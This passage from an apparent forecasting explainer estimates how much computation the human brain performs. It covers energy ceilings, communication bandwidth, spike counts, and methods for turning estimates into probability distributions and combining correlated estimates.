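The forum post *Brain Efficiency* argues that kT ln 2 is the wrong standard for both chips and brains. A device can erase a bit with that little energy only if it works infinitely slowly or gets the wrong result half the time. The post estimates that erasing a bit in practice takes between 0.1 electronvolts for an unreliable bit and 1 electronvolt for a reliable one, or about 5 to 54 times the minimum at body temperature. On 20 watts, the brain could therefore erase at most 1e20 to 1e21 bits per second.

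The post goes further and treats a synapse's work as an 8-bit analog multiplication, which it estimates takes about 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each. At that energy per multiplication, 20 watts would support only about 1e16 multiplications per second, well inside Carlsmith's mechanism range. This ceiling would be far more informative, but it depends on how precise synapses are. According to the post, the energy required rises exponentially with precision, and many synapses are much less precise than 8 bits.

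### How little of the energy may go to computation

If most of the brain's energy goes to sending signals, a ceiling based on all 20 watts is too high. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, tried to separate the energy used for computing from the energy used for communicating, which includes spikes and the release of chemical transmitters. They started with a mathematical definition of what a neuron computes and asked how many synapses would give it the most bits per joule. Their formula treats the two kinds of energy use separately, and they then audited the human cortex's energy use in the same two categories.

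Levy and Calvert attribute only 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. As a check, they predicted in two ways how many synaptic transmissions it takes to make a neuron fire, and got 2,500 and 2,000. The agreement gives their framework some support, though it doesn't directly test the figure of 0.1 watts. Their 2020 preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, gave 0.2 watts for computation and just over 20 times as much for communication. The figure for computation therefore halved within a year, but a factor of two is minor here.

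At the Landauer minimum, 0.1 watts is enough for about 3e19 erasures per second. If this were all the energy available for the work that a computer has to reproduce, the upper bound would fall by a factor of 200. But the 0.1 watts excludes the cerebellum and everything else outside the cortex. It also depends on how computation is distinguished from communication. If releasing transmitter at a synapse helps to process a signal as well as pass it on, some of the 3.5 watts attributed to communication should count as computation.

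Levy and Calvert's audit also suggests that the brain computes far less than even this reduced upper bound allows. They find that a neuron's computation uses 1e8 times the ideal amount of energy per bit. At that efficiency, the cortex could process about 3e11 bits per second with 0.1 watts, or fewer than 20 bits per second for each neuron. Producing one bit of information might take many FLOPs, so 3e11 isn't an estimate of brain compute.

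How far the brain is from the limit depends heavily on what counts as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication and predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation runs close to the physical limit. *Brain Efficiency* puts the whole brain within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for its size, because it counts the energy needed to carry signals along all the brain's wiring as unavoidable.

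### Which estimates the ceiling affects

A ceiling of 7e21 FLOP/s is nearly seven orders of magnitude above 1e15, and it would hold equally well if brain compute were 1e13 or 1e17, so it does very little to help a forecaster decide where to centre their distribution. Better measurements of the brain's power use wouldn't change this, since halving the 20-watt estimate would lower the ceiling by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

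A forecaster can also get a central estimate from energy use by assuming how much energy each of the brain's own operations uses. In 1989, Ralph Merkle divided 10 watts by 5e-15 joules, his figure for moving a spike from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next, and got 2e15 operations per second. But this method loses the energy bound's main advantage because the forecaster must choose which event counts as an operation, as in a mechanism estimate.

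The upper bound matters more for the highest estimates, such as the 2e21 FLOP/s that comes from running a seven-layer network for every neuron. Doing that arithmetic with ordinary 8-bit operations would take at least 48 watts, more than twice what the brain uses. Real neurons therefore can't be doing the same calculation in the same way, although they might get the same result by a process that erases fewer bits.

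The bound also counts against the idea that a cell computes with the states of all its molecules. According to *Metabolic limits on classical information processing by biological cells* (2021), updating a complete description of its own molecules even once a second would take a cell 1e10 to 1e15 times more energy than it has. That calculation assumes that every bit uses energy at every update, even if the bit doesn't change, which is a stricter rule than Landauer's.

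This ceiling does not limit how much computing power it takes to emulate the brain's biology. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for their more detailed emulations, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s, are above the ceiling, but both could be correct, because a computer may need many FLOPs to simulate a physical process that erases hardly any bits.

Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that the tasks require more than 7e21 FLOP/s, and he suspects that 1e21 and even 1e20 are more than enough. Some of the experts he consulted took numbers in this range or higher seriously, or had no firm view, so a forecaster should leave some probability above the ceiling. Carlsmith's confidence in the ceiling comes partly from the other methods, which generally give lower figures. Treating his judgement about the ceiling and a mechanism estimate as independent would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

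## Estimating from communication bandwidth

A computer's arithmetic units sit idle if data arrives too slowly, and faster delivery helps little if there are too few units to process the data. Engineers with a fixed budget therefore balance the two, so the rate at which a computer moves information gives some indication of how fast it can calculate. The brain may reflect a similar balance, since its axons take up much of its volume and signalling uses much of its energy.

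Carlsmith calls estimates based on this idea the communication method. They need two premises:

- The brain moves information between its parts at certain rates, which differ with distance.
- If the brain moves information at those rates, a certain number of FLOP/s is probably enough to match its performance.

The method is attractive because the brain's communication may be easier to measure than its computation. Spikes seem to carry nearly all of the brain's long-distance messages, and counting them is easier than deciding how many operations a cell performs.

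### Counting spikes as traversed edges

One supercomputer benchmark measures how fast a machine moves data, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The benchmark program builds a large random graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links called edges. It picks 64 starting nodes and follows the edges outward from each, visiting its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The search takes very little arithmetic, so the score depends mainly on how fast the machine can fetch data from scattered places in its memory or from other processors.

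A brain can't run this program, but AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, first published in 2015, treats neurons as nodes and synapses as edges. Each spike that arrives at a synapse then counts as one traversal:

> 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS

To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers and found that they averaged 1.7e9 TEPS for every 1e12 FLOP/s:

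> low: 1.8e13 ÷ 1.7e9 × 1e12 = about 1e16 FLOP/s
>
> high: 6.4e14 ÷ 1.7e9 × 1e12 = about 4e17 FLOP/s

AI Impacts published a slightly lower range, 9e15 to 3.4e17, because it used the median of the eight machines, 1.9e9, instead of the mean.

The conversion amounts to about 590 FLOPs per traversal. This estimate therefore multiplies the same count of spikes at synapses used in the mechanism estimate by 590, whereas Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for a spike's immediate effect. The 590 comes from how much arithmetic those supercomputers could do in the time they took to follow one link, not from anything a synapse does.

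### Whether a brain is balanced like a supercomputer

The eight machines had similar ratios, roughly 1e9 to 2e9 TEPS per 1e12 FLOP/s. This shows that their engineers made similar choices, but it is weak evidence about the brain's ratio. AI Impacts notes that it hasn't investigated how similar the brain's ratio is likely to be.

The machines also seem to have had more arithmetic capacity than they could use on problems like this one. AI Impacts quotes Richard Murphy of Sandia, who described a "tremendous imbalance" between how fast computers calculate and how fast they move data. Researchers created the benchmark partly to draw attention to that problem. If the brain doesn't have the same surplus of computation, the conversion overestimates its computing power.

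The brain's graph also differs from the benchmark's. Each node in the benchmark has about 32 links, while AI Impacts calculates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of links. The brain's wiring may also be more local than a random graph, which would make its links easier for a computer to follow. A computer would then need fewer FLOP/s per TEPS, which is another reason to suspect the estimate is too high.

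On the other hand, the calculation leaves out communication inside neurons. If branches of dendrites act as separate processing units, the brain has more nodes and edges than AI Impacts counted.

Even if the conversion is wrong, the TEPS figure is useful for planning hardware. AI Impacts interprets it as a minimum for any computer that simulates the brain's connections and spikes. Sequoia, the highest-scoring supercomputer in November 2014, reached 2.3e13 TEPS, near the low end of the brain's estimated range.

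### Measuring axons in bytes

Christiano made a different estimate in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, starting with the information in the timing of a spike. If a neuron fires once a second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, the spike can fall in any of 1,000 slots, which gives log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. Precision to the nearest microsecond would only double this.

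About 1e8 axons cross the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. At 10 bits a second each, they carry 1e9 bits, or a little over 1e8 bytes, per second. Using estimates of the total length of the brain's axons and dendrites, Christiano thought the brain probably moves no more than 1e9 bytes a second over long distances and 1e11 over short ones, where each neuron can reach about 10 million others.

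These figures may be too high. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that neurons from many species convey about 2 bits per spike, a fifth of what Christiano assumed.

He then compared the brain with the V100. The chip moves 1e12 bytes a second to and from its own memory, ten times his short-distance figure for the brain, and 3e11 bytes a second to and from other hardware, 300 times his long-distance figure. He argued that if you know only how two computers compare in one respect, your median guess should be that they compare similarly in another. The V100 performs 1e14 FLOP/s, so this reasoning suggests 1e14 FLOP/s or less for the brain.

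But forecasters can also compare the brain with a V100 on memory and power use. Carlsmith points out that if each synapse stores about a byte, it would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to match the brain's memory. Together those chips would perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s. Matching the brain's power use instead would give a much lower estimate, because a single V100 uses 15 times as much power as a brain.

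The memory comparison depends on whether the brain uses all the storage its synapses could provide. Zheng and Meister put that capacity at about 50 terabytes. They also calculate that a person's genome and everything they could memorise in a hundred years, learning day and night at a champion's rate, would total less than 5 gigabytes, which would fit on one V100. Their calculation assumes that experience doesn't shape the brain much faster than people can consciously memorise things, though they acknowledge that it could in principle.

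### Why the two estimates disagree

AI Impacts' range starts at 1e16 FLOP/s, 100 times the highest figure that Christiano's comparison suggests. Memory bandwidth helps explain the difference. The V100 can perform 100 FLOPs for every byte it moves to or from its memory. In the table below, the first two rows scale Christiano's figures in strict proportion to the V100, which he did not do himself. The third row applies the V100's ratio to AI Impacts' count of spikes at synapses, assuming that each spike moves one byte when it arrives at a synapse.

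| What counts as communication | Brain's rate | Hardware ratio | Implied FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance signals | 1e9 bytes/s | V100, about 330 FLOPs per byte off the chip | 3e11 |
| Short-distance signals | 1e11 bytes/s | V100, 100 FLOPs per byte of memory bandwidth | 1e13 |
| Each spike at each synapse, one byte each | 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 bytes/s | V100, 100 FLOPs per byte of memory bandwidth | 2e15 to 6e16 |
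| Each spike at each synapse, as a traversed edge | 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS | Eight supercomputers, about 590 FLOPs per traversal | 1e16 to 4e17 |

Switching from the supercomputers' ratio to the V100's lowers the estimate by a factor of about six. This may be partly because a chip reaches its rated bandwidth only when it reads long runs of neighbouring data, while the TEPS benchmark requires it to read scattered data. The method of counting spikes matters far more. The second and third rows use the same chip and ratio but differ by a factor of 180 to 6,400.

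One spike typically reaches thousands of synapses. In information theory, thousands of copies of a message contain no more information than one, which supports counting the spike once. But a conventional computer simulating the brain has to look up a separate weight for every synapse the spike reaches. With one-byte weights, a V100 could look up at most 1e12 weights a second, while at least 1.8e13 spikes arrive at the brain's synapses each second. The brain avoids this traffic because it stores each weight at the synapse that uses it. The V100 therefore has more bandwidth than the brain if each spike counts once, but at most 1/18 of the brain's bandwidth if every arrival counts.

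Neither way of counting is clearly correct for estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough with the right software. A program that doesn't model every synapse wouldn't need to look up every weight.

The hardware ratio also depends on what a chip is for. Christiano noted that CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, do less computation per unit of communication than the graphics chips used for AI. Applying a CPU's ratio to the brain would give a very low estimate. The V100 is several generations old, but a newer chip that did three times as many FLOPs per byte would raise the estimates in the first three rows by only half an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the gap between the two ways of counting.

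### What the balance can show about very high estimates

A more careful version of the method would work out how much a system gains from extra communication and how much from extra computation. Christiano started from the idea that both have diminishing returns, which makes an even split of resources reasonable in many cases. Devoting half the resources to communication should provide at least half the possible benefit of communication. Reducing that share to a quarter would increase the resources for computation by only 50%.

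He thought that current supercomputers use comparable amounts of energy for computation and communication. The brain may not, if Levy and Calvert are right that the cortex uses far more for communication. The brain could still do a lot of computation, because each operation might use very little energy.

The same reasoning counts against very high estimates of brain compute. If the brain performed the equivalent of 1e20 FLOP/s with the modest bandwidth that Christiano estimated, it would probably work better with less computation and more communication, and natural selection should have favoured that change. Even if the brain does perform that much computation, a computer with more bandwidth might do the same tasks with far fewer FLOP/s, because extra computation helps less when communication is scarce.

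Carlsmith includes both estimates (1e14 or less, and 1e16 to 3e17) in his results, but he gives them little weight because he hadn't investigated them much. He also raises three problems with the method. The best balance between communication and computation varies from task to task, the balance in computers has changed over time, and evolution worked under different constraints from engineers. Estimates from this method could therefore be off by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

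### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's paper is best known for a much smaller estimate, that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. They base this on how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring any variation that doesn't matter to the task.

An advanced typist enters 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A record holder took in one of 4.3e19 possible arrangements, about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. Other activities in the survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

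Zheng and Meister calculate that each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6e9 bits a second. They estimate that sensory input exceeds behavioural output by a factor of about 1e8 and say that nobody has explained the difference.

The figure of 10 bits a second measures output, so it can't serve as the brain's bandwidth in this method. At the V100's ratio of 100 FLOPs per byte, it would imply that 125 FLOP/s is enough to match a person. A computer can also do a lot of computation to produce a few bits. For example, EfficientNet-B2 uses 1e9 FLOPs per picture to choose among 1,000 categories, and that choice contains at most 10 bits of information.

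Communication inside the brain is much faster than its output. If each of 1e11 neurons fires 0.1 to 1 times a second and each spike carries 2 bits, together they send 2e10 to 2e11 bits a second, at least two billion times the rate of behaviour. Zheng and Meister note that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour.

Sensory input isn't a measure of internal bandwidth, because the retina compresses the signal before it reaches the brain. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 1e8 bits a second or less, based on a million fibres that each fire 50 times a second under strong stimulation. *The restless brain* gives figures of only 1e6 bits a second leaving the retina and 1e4 reaching the input layer of the primary visual cortex. Some of the difference may arise because the first estimate is of what the nerve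 could carry and the second is of what it normally carries. Even so, a gap of two orders of magnitude for such a well-studied pathway suggests that estimates for the whole brain are very rough.

The figure for behaviour also leaves out much of what the brain does to produce it. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The choice of turn counts towards the 10 bits, but the grip, the finger movements and the corrections made by touch don't. Jiang considers it an open question whether the brain also has a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. In *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at the university, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

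Because behaviour is slow, much of the brain's machinery might seem unnecessary. Zheng and Meister mention a simulated circuit of just 2,000 simple neurons that reproduces many features of how monkeys make decisions about what they see. But they reject noise and redundancy as the only reasons the brain needs billions of neurons, since single neurons can be very precise and there is little evidence that the brain keeps duplicates. They suggest that many neurons may instead direct the flow of information as a person switches between small tasks several times a second. Making tea, for example, involves 45 such tasks. Most experiments would miss this activity because they have animals repeat one simple task.

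## Turning each estimate into a probability distribution

The estimating methods give ranges and ceilings, which a forecaster must turn into probability distributions before combining them. For each range, the forecaster has to decide how likely the true figure is to fall inside it and how to spread the remaining probability outside it. Researchers who publish ranges for brain compute rarely specify either.

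### Reading a range as an interval

Carlsmith presents his mechanism range, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, as a ballpark that covers the kinds of model he finds plausible. He warns that his low and high figures are "neither principled nor fully independent". He doesn't assign a probability to the range, so the forecaster has to supply one.

On a logarithmic scale the range runs from 13 to 17, so a normal curve centred on it has a median of 15, two orders of magnitude from each endpoint. 95% of the curve's probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, 80% within 1.28 and 50% within 0.67. Dividing two by each of these numbers gives the standard deviation when the range is read as a 95%, 80% or 50% interval.

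| Reading of 1e13 to 1e17 | Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Chance of more than 1e18 | Chance of more than 1e21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 1.0 | 0.16% | about 2 in a billion |
| 80% interval | 1.6 | 2.7% | 0.006% |
| 50% interval | 3.0 | 16% | 2% |

All three curves have the same median, but their probabilities of exceeding 1e18 FLOP/s differ by a factor of about 100. Carlsmith's other conclusions don't settle which curve to use. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required, which is compatible with all three. If he meant a figure close to 10%, even the widest curve has too little probability above that level.

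The spread of other people's estimates is also a poor guide to how wide the distribution should be, because most of them share a method. Carlsmith lists nine estimates, from Ralph Merkle's in 1989 to Max Tegmark's in 2017, with values between about 1e12 and 1e17. They differ mainly because their authors assumed different synapse counts and firing rates. Estimates built on other assumptions can be far higher. Paul Thagard counted proteins as processors and got 1e21 calculations per second, and Tim Dettmers included computations in dendrites and got 1e21 FLOP/s.

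### Passing uncertainty through a product

A forecaster can instead build the mechanism curve from its inputs. Suppose that the ranges for synapses (1e14 to 1e15), spikes per second (0.1 to 1) and FLOPs per spike (1 to 100) are each 90% intervals, and that the three errors are independent. On the logarithmic scale the midpoints are 14.5, −0.5 and 1, which add up to 15. The intervals extend 0.5, 0.5 and 1 to either side. When independent normal errors add, the squares of these distances add:

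> √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) = 1.22

The 90% interval for the product therefore runs from 13.78 to 16.22 on the log scale, or about 6e13 to 1.7e16 FLOP/s, a factor of about 280. Multiplying the endpoints gives a wider range, 1e13 to 1e17, a factor of 10,000, because it treats all three inputs as extreme in the same direction at once. Each input has a 5% chance of falling below its low figure, so all three do so only once in 8,000 times. Under these assumptions, 1e13 to 1e17 is a 99.3% interval.

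The same formula shows which measurements would help most. Knowing the number of synapses exactly would lower the 1.22 only slightly, to 1.12, while knowing the FLOPs per spike exactly would lower it to 0.71.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Some correlations between inputs would narrow the interval. For example, a brain with more synapses per neuron probably uses more energy on each spike, so its energy supply can support fewer spikes. Other correlations would widen the interval. Carlsmith has the impression that experts consistently lean towards either simplicity or complexity, so someone who relies on them may make errors in the same direction on several inputs. If each pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the 90% interval would run from 2.2e13 to 4.6e16. If the correlation were perfect, it would be 1e13 to 1e17 again.

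These formulas work only when the inputs are multiplied together and each has a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale. For anything else, forecasters use Monte Carlo sampling. A program draws a random value for each input from its distribution, does the calculation and stores the result. On the logarithmic scale, one draw might be 14.7 for synapses, −0.8 for the firing rate and 1.3 for FLOPs per spike, which add up to 15.2, or 1.6e15 FLOP/s. After 10,000 draws, the program sorts the results, and the 500th and 9,500th mark the ends of the 90% interval to within a few hundredths of an order of magnitude. To correlate the inputs, the program draws one extra number in each round and shifts every input up or down with it.

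Sampling can also account for doubt about the method. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a program has to update every synapse each millisecond, which takes 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update. The sampler then draws from that range a fifth of the time and uses the original three inputs otherwise. The median rises only from 1e15 to 1.7e15, but the top of the 90% interval rises thirtyfold, from 1.7e16 to about 5e17. One doubtful assumption can therefore affect the upper tail more than all three measured or guessed ranges combined.

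Correlation has a different effect when quantities are added. Suppose that signalling at synapses, firing and learning each have a median of 1e15 FLOP/s and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If they rise and fall together, the median of their sum is 3e15. If they are independent, there are three chances for a high value, so the largest of the three has a median of 6.6e15, and the median of the sum is higher still. Carlsmith's three components are closer to the first case, because he based the figures for synapses and learning on the same spike count.

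### Estimates and one-sided claims

A normal curve bounds the answer from above and below, but much of the evidence bounds it only from above. AI Impacts' bandwidth figure is two-sided, because AI Impacts tried to estimate the brain's actual computing power. Christiano's comparison with a V100, which gave 1e14 FLOP/s or less, is one-sided, as is any claim that a budget is enough. For example, a 50% credence that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough doesn't determine whether the minimum is likely to be just below 1e15 or a million times smaller.

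Fitting a normal curve to such claims can give absurd results. If a forecaster takes Carlsmith's conclusions to mean exactly a 50% chance that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain and a 90% chance that 1e21 is, the normal curve that fits both has a standard deviation of 4.7 orders of magnitude. That curve gives a 5% chance that 2e7 FLOP/s is enough, which no evidence supports and which is a fiftieth of what Moravec allowed for the retina alone. Because the curve is symmetric, allowing for very high figures gives the same probability to very low ones. A curve with a larger standard deviation above the median than below it avoids the problem.

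One-sidedness also affects where to centre the curve. The forecaster's question allows any program, so a curve based on a neuron-by-neuron model may need to be centred lower. How much lower depends on how efficient the brain's own methods are.

### A ceiling that may be wrong

The energy bound provides no median or standard deviation, so it shouldn't get its own curve. A forecaster can use it to reduce the probability that other curves place above 7e21 FLOP/s (21.85 on the logarithmic scale), but shouldn't remove that probability entirely. The bound is uncertain because it depends on the claims that the brain's smallest useful operation uses at least the Landauer minimum of energy and that one FLOP can stand in for each such operation.

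Suppose that the forecaster has a credence of 90% that the ceiling holds. The probability above it is then multiplied by the remaining 10%, and the whole distribution is rescaled to total one. With t for the trust in the ceiling and q for the original probability above it:

> new probability above the ceiling = (1 − t) × q ÷ (1 − t × q)

Someone who knew so little that they spread their credence evenly over the exponents from 12 to 25 would put 24% above the ceiling of 7e21. Accounting for the ceiling would reduce that to about 3%. The ceiling makes little difference to narrower distributions. Even the widest curve in the table above, with a standard deviation of 3.0, has only 1% above the ceiling before this adjustment and 0.1% after it.

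The trust of 90% is a judgement. One way to reach it is to give each of the two claims a 95% chance of being true and treat them as independent, since 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90. The 90% should reflect only the arguments about energy, because the low figures from the other methods have their own curves. Carlsmith counts the energy arguments as an independent source of evidence because some of them still apply if the specific assumptions of the other methods are wrong.

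A forecaster could also add lower ceilings, such as 4e20 FLOP/s for 16-bit operations that erase one of their inputs, and place less trust in each. These ceilings would affect more of the distribution, but they depend on stronger assumptions about what the brain does.

### Asking experts for their distributions

A forecaster who doesn't want to choose the widths alone can ask neuroscientists. In structured elicitation, experts give quantiles, which are values that the true answer has a stated chance of falling below. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of treatments for obstetric fistula, describes the usual form. For each question, the expert gives a median, a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value and a wider range with a 90% chance. For brain compute, the forecaster could ask which compute budgets the expert thinks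 have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being enough.

An expert's answers needn't be symmetric around the median. Suppose an expert gives 13.5, 15 and 18 on the logarithmic scale. A single normal curve fitted to the two outer values would have a median of 15.75, which on the original scale is more than five times the expert's own. Joining two half-curves at 15, with standard deviations of 0.9 below and 1.8 above, keeps all three answers. Showing experts the resulting curve also helps. In *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models*, a study of traumatic stress in children with burns, three experts adjusted their distributions after seeing them drawn, although some participants may still have been overconfident.

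The fistula study used the Classical Model, a procedure that also tests the experts. According to *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions on closely related subjects. The organisers already know the answers to the calibration questions or will learn them before the study ends. Experts who do well on the calibration questions get more weight.

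*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, about a World Health Organization project on foodborne disease, describes scoring experts on statistical accuracy and informativeness. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time gets a low score for accuracy. The informativeness score favors concentrated answers over ranges too wide to be useful, but even large changes in an expert's quantiles affect it only modestly.

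Some evidence suggests that this weighting works. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* describes a test by Eggstaff and colleagues on 62 earlier studies. They split each study's calibration questions into two groups in every possible way, set the weights using one group, and compared the weighted forecasts with equally weighted ones on the other. The commentary presents the results as strong support for performance weights, though its authors were defending their own use of the method.

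The choice of experts can change the answer a great deal. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 calibration questions and estimated the chance that various patients would die within 30 days. Only two of them, both surgical residents, were well calibrated, and together they received 93% of the weight. The pooled estimates for the different patients ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights. Without those two residents, the study would have had no well-calibrated participants. However, 14 questions are a small basis for giving two people nearly all the weight.

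The effect of choosing experts may be larger for brain compute. An informal poll at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop pointed to levels of detail that need between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s. Various experts Carlsmith consulted were sympathetic to 1e13 to 1e17, which doesn't overlap with the workshop's range. Some of the gap exists because the workshop was about emulating a brain, which is more demanding than matching its performance. However, Carlsmith thinks strong selection effects probably determined who attended. His own experts had to be willing to talk, and earlier interviewees recommended some of them. Many told him that views on the subject can come partly from gut feeling, the tradition someone trained in, or wanting their own research to be important.

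Including only experts who are willing to name three quantiles would create another bias, because it would leave out some of the most uncertain. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists who have formed an opinion favour fairly simple models, but others remain agnostic.

Nobody knows how much computing the brain does, so organisers can't test experts' calibration on that question. They could ask instead about unpublished measurements, such as the average firing rate in a newly recorded region or how many of a neuron's spikes a given model predicts. Good answers would show that an expert knows how uncertain such measurements are. They would be weaker evidence that the expert can judge how much biological detail a working program could leave out, which is a more important skill.

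### Inputs for the worked example

The remaining steps use one example with the illustrative inputs below. Another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. Each curve is normal on the logarithmic scale and describes the minimum sufficient budget, assuming its method is sound.

| Line of evidence | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval, FLOP/s | Credence that 1e15 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
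| Mechanism | 15 | 1 | 2e13 to 4e16 | 50% |
| Vision | 16 | 2 | 5e12 to 2e19 | 31% |
| Bandwidth | 16.8 | 1.5 | 2e14 to 2e19 | 12% |
| Energy | Ceiling at 21.85, trusted at 90% | – | – | – |

The mechanism mean is the midpoint of Carlsmith's range. Treating that range as a 95% interval gives a standard deviation of 1, and so does multiplying the three inputs with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. The resulting probability of more than 1e18 FLOP/s is only about 1 in 700. A probability that low is reasonable only if counting spikes is the right approach, so the forecaster has to allow separately for the chance that it isn't.

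For vision, the estimates scaled up from the retina run from 1e12 to 1e20. On a log10 scale, their midpoint is 16, and treating this range as a 95% interval gives a standard deviation of about 2. The estimates from the visual cortex run from 1e13 to 3e17, with a lower midpoint of about 15.2, and newer retina models make the highest figures less likely. A mean of 16 may therefore be somewhat high.

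The bandwidth mean is the midpoint of 1e16 to 4e17, the range obtained by combining AI Impacts' count of spikes at synapses with its average ratio for supercomputers. Treating that range as a 90% interval would give a standard deviation of only 0.5, but that means assuming the ratio is known. If we are 90% confident that the right ratio for a brain is within a factor of 200 of that average, the standard deviation rises to about 1.5. Even then, the probability of 1e14 or less, the range that Christiano's comparison supports, is only 3%. A forecaster who preferred his way of counting would centre the curve almost three orders of magnitude lower.

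## Combining the distributions

The three curves in the example have medians of 1e15, 1e16 and about 6e16 FLOP/s, and the forecaster needs to combine them into one. How narrow the combined curve should be depends mostly on how much the lines of evidence overlap. Three estimates are much better than one if they are independent, but hardly better than the best of them if they mostly repeat each other.

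### How much the lines of evidence share

The mechanism estimate and AI Impacts' bandwidth estimate use the same count of spikes at synapses, so an error in that count affects both. A vision comparison scaled up by synapses also uses the same synapse count. Carlsmith consulted some of the same people about several methods; Christiano, for example, gave opinions on synapses, bandwidth and the energy that operations need. The experts' preferences for simple or complex models can affect every line of evidence at once.

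The synapse counts and firing rates shared by the mechanism and bandwidth estimates make them only weakly correlated. If the ranges for these two inputs are 90% intervals, as before, each has a standard deviation of 0.30 orders of magnitude, and together they give the estimates a covariance of 0.30² + 0.30², or about 0.18. Dividing by the product of the two curves' standard deviations, 1 and 1.5, gives a correlation of 0.12. Most of the uncertainty is in the FLOPs per spike and the hardware ratio, which the two estimates don't share. Any higher correlation has to come from shared biases, which nobody has measured. The example uses a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of lines, which is a judgement like its other inputs.

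A simple formula shows what that correlation costs. If n estimates have errors of equal variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average is:

> σ² ÷ n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally precise:

> effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

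For three lines correlated at 0.5, the effective number of independent lines is 1.5. It rises to 2.1 if the correlation is 0.2 and falls to 1.2 if it is 0.8. More lines wouldn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred lines would be worth slightly less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low".

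*Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) uses the same variance formula to study experts who compare forecasts before reporting them. In the model, these conversations don't bias the average, but they can make it less precise. Precision falls most when one central expert talks to everyone else, because that person's errors then enter every forecast. A small field in which many people start from the same few surveys may have a similar problem.

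### Allowing for dependent errors

The effective number applies to estimates of equal precision, but the example's curves have different widths. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a method that allows for both. The forecaster writes down a matrix with the variance of each line's error and the covariance of each pair, then inverts it. Each line's weight is proportional to the sum of its row in the inverted matrix, and the variance of the combined estimate is one divided by the sum of all the entries. For the example's inputs, the results are:

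| Correlation between each pair | Weights: mechanism, vision, bandwidth | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59, 0.15, 0.26 | 15.6 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.73, 0.06, 0.21 | 15.4 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.88, −0.04, 0.16 | 15.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 1.13, −0.20, 0.07 | 14.9 | 0.96 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the other two lines of evidence to the mechanism curve reduces the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.98.

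At a correlation of 0.7, the combined mean is lower than all three original means. This follows from the assumptions that the errors usually go in the same direction and that the vision estimate's errors are usually larger. A vision estimate above the mechanism estimate then suggests that both are too high, so the best guess is below both. A forecaster who had measured the correlation should accept this result, but one who had guessed it probably shouldn't, since a guess of 0.5 would bring the mean back above 15. Winkler warned that the combined distribution is "quite sensitive" to the degree of dependence.

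Combining the underlying evidence would be better than combining the distributions drawn from it. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, describe this as the theoretical ideal, though it is rarely possible because experts often can't say exactly what their opinions rest on. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied the problem facing a decision maker whose experts share some of their information. A forecaster estimating brain compute can model part of what is shared. In each round, a Monte Carlo program can draw the synapse count and firing rate once and use them in both the mechanism and bandwidth estimates. The forecaster can then calculate the correlation these inputs create instead of guessing it, but this method doesn't account for shared leanings.

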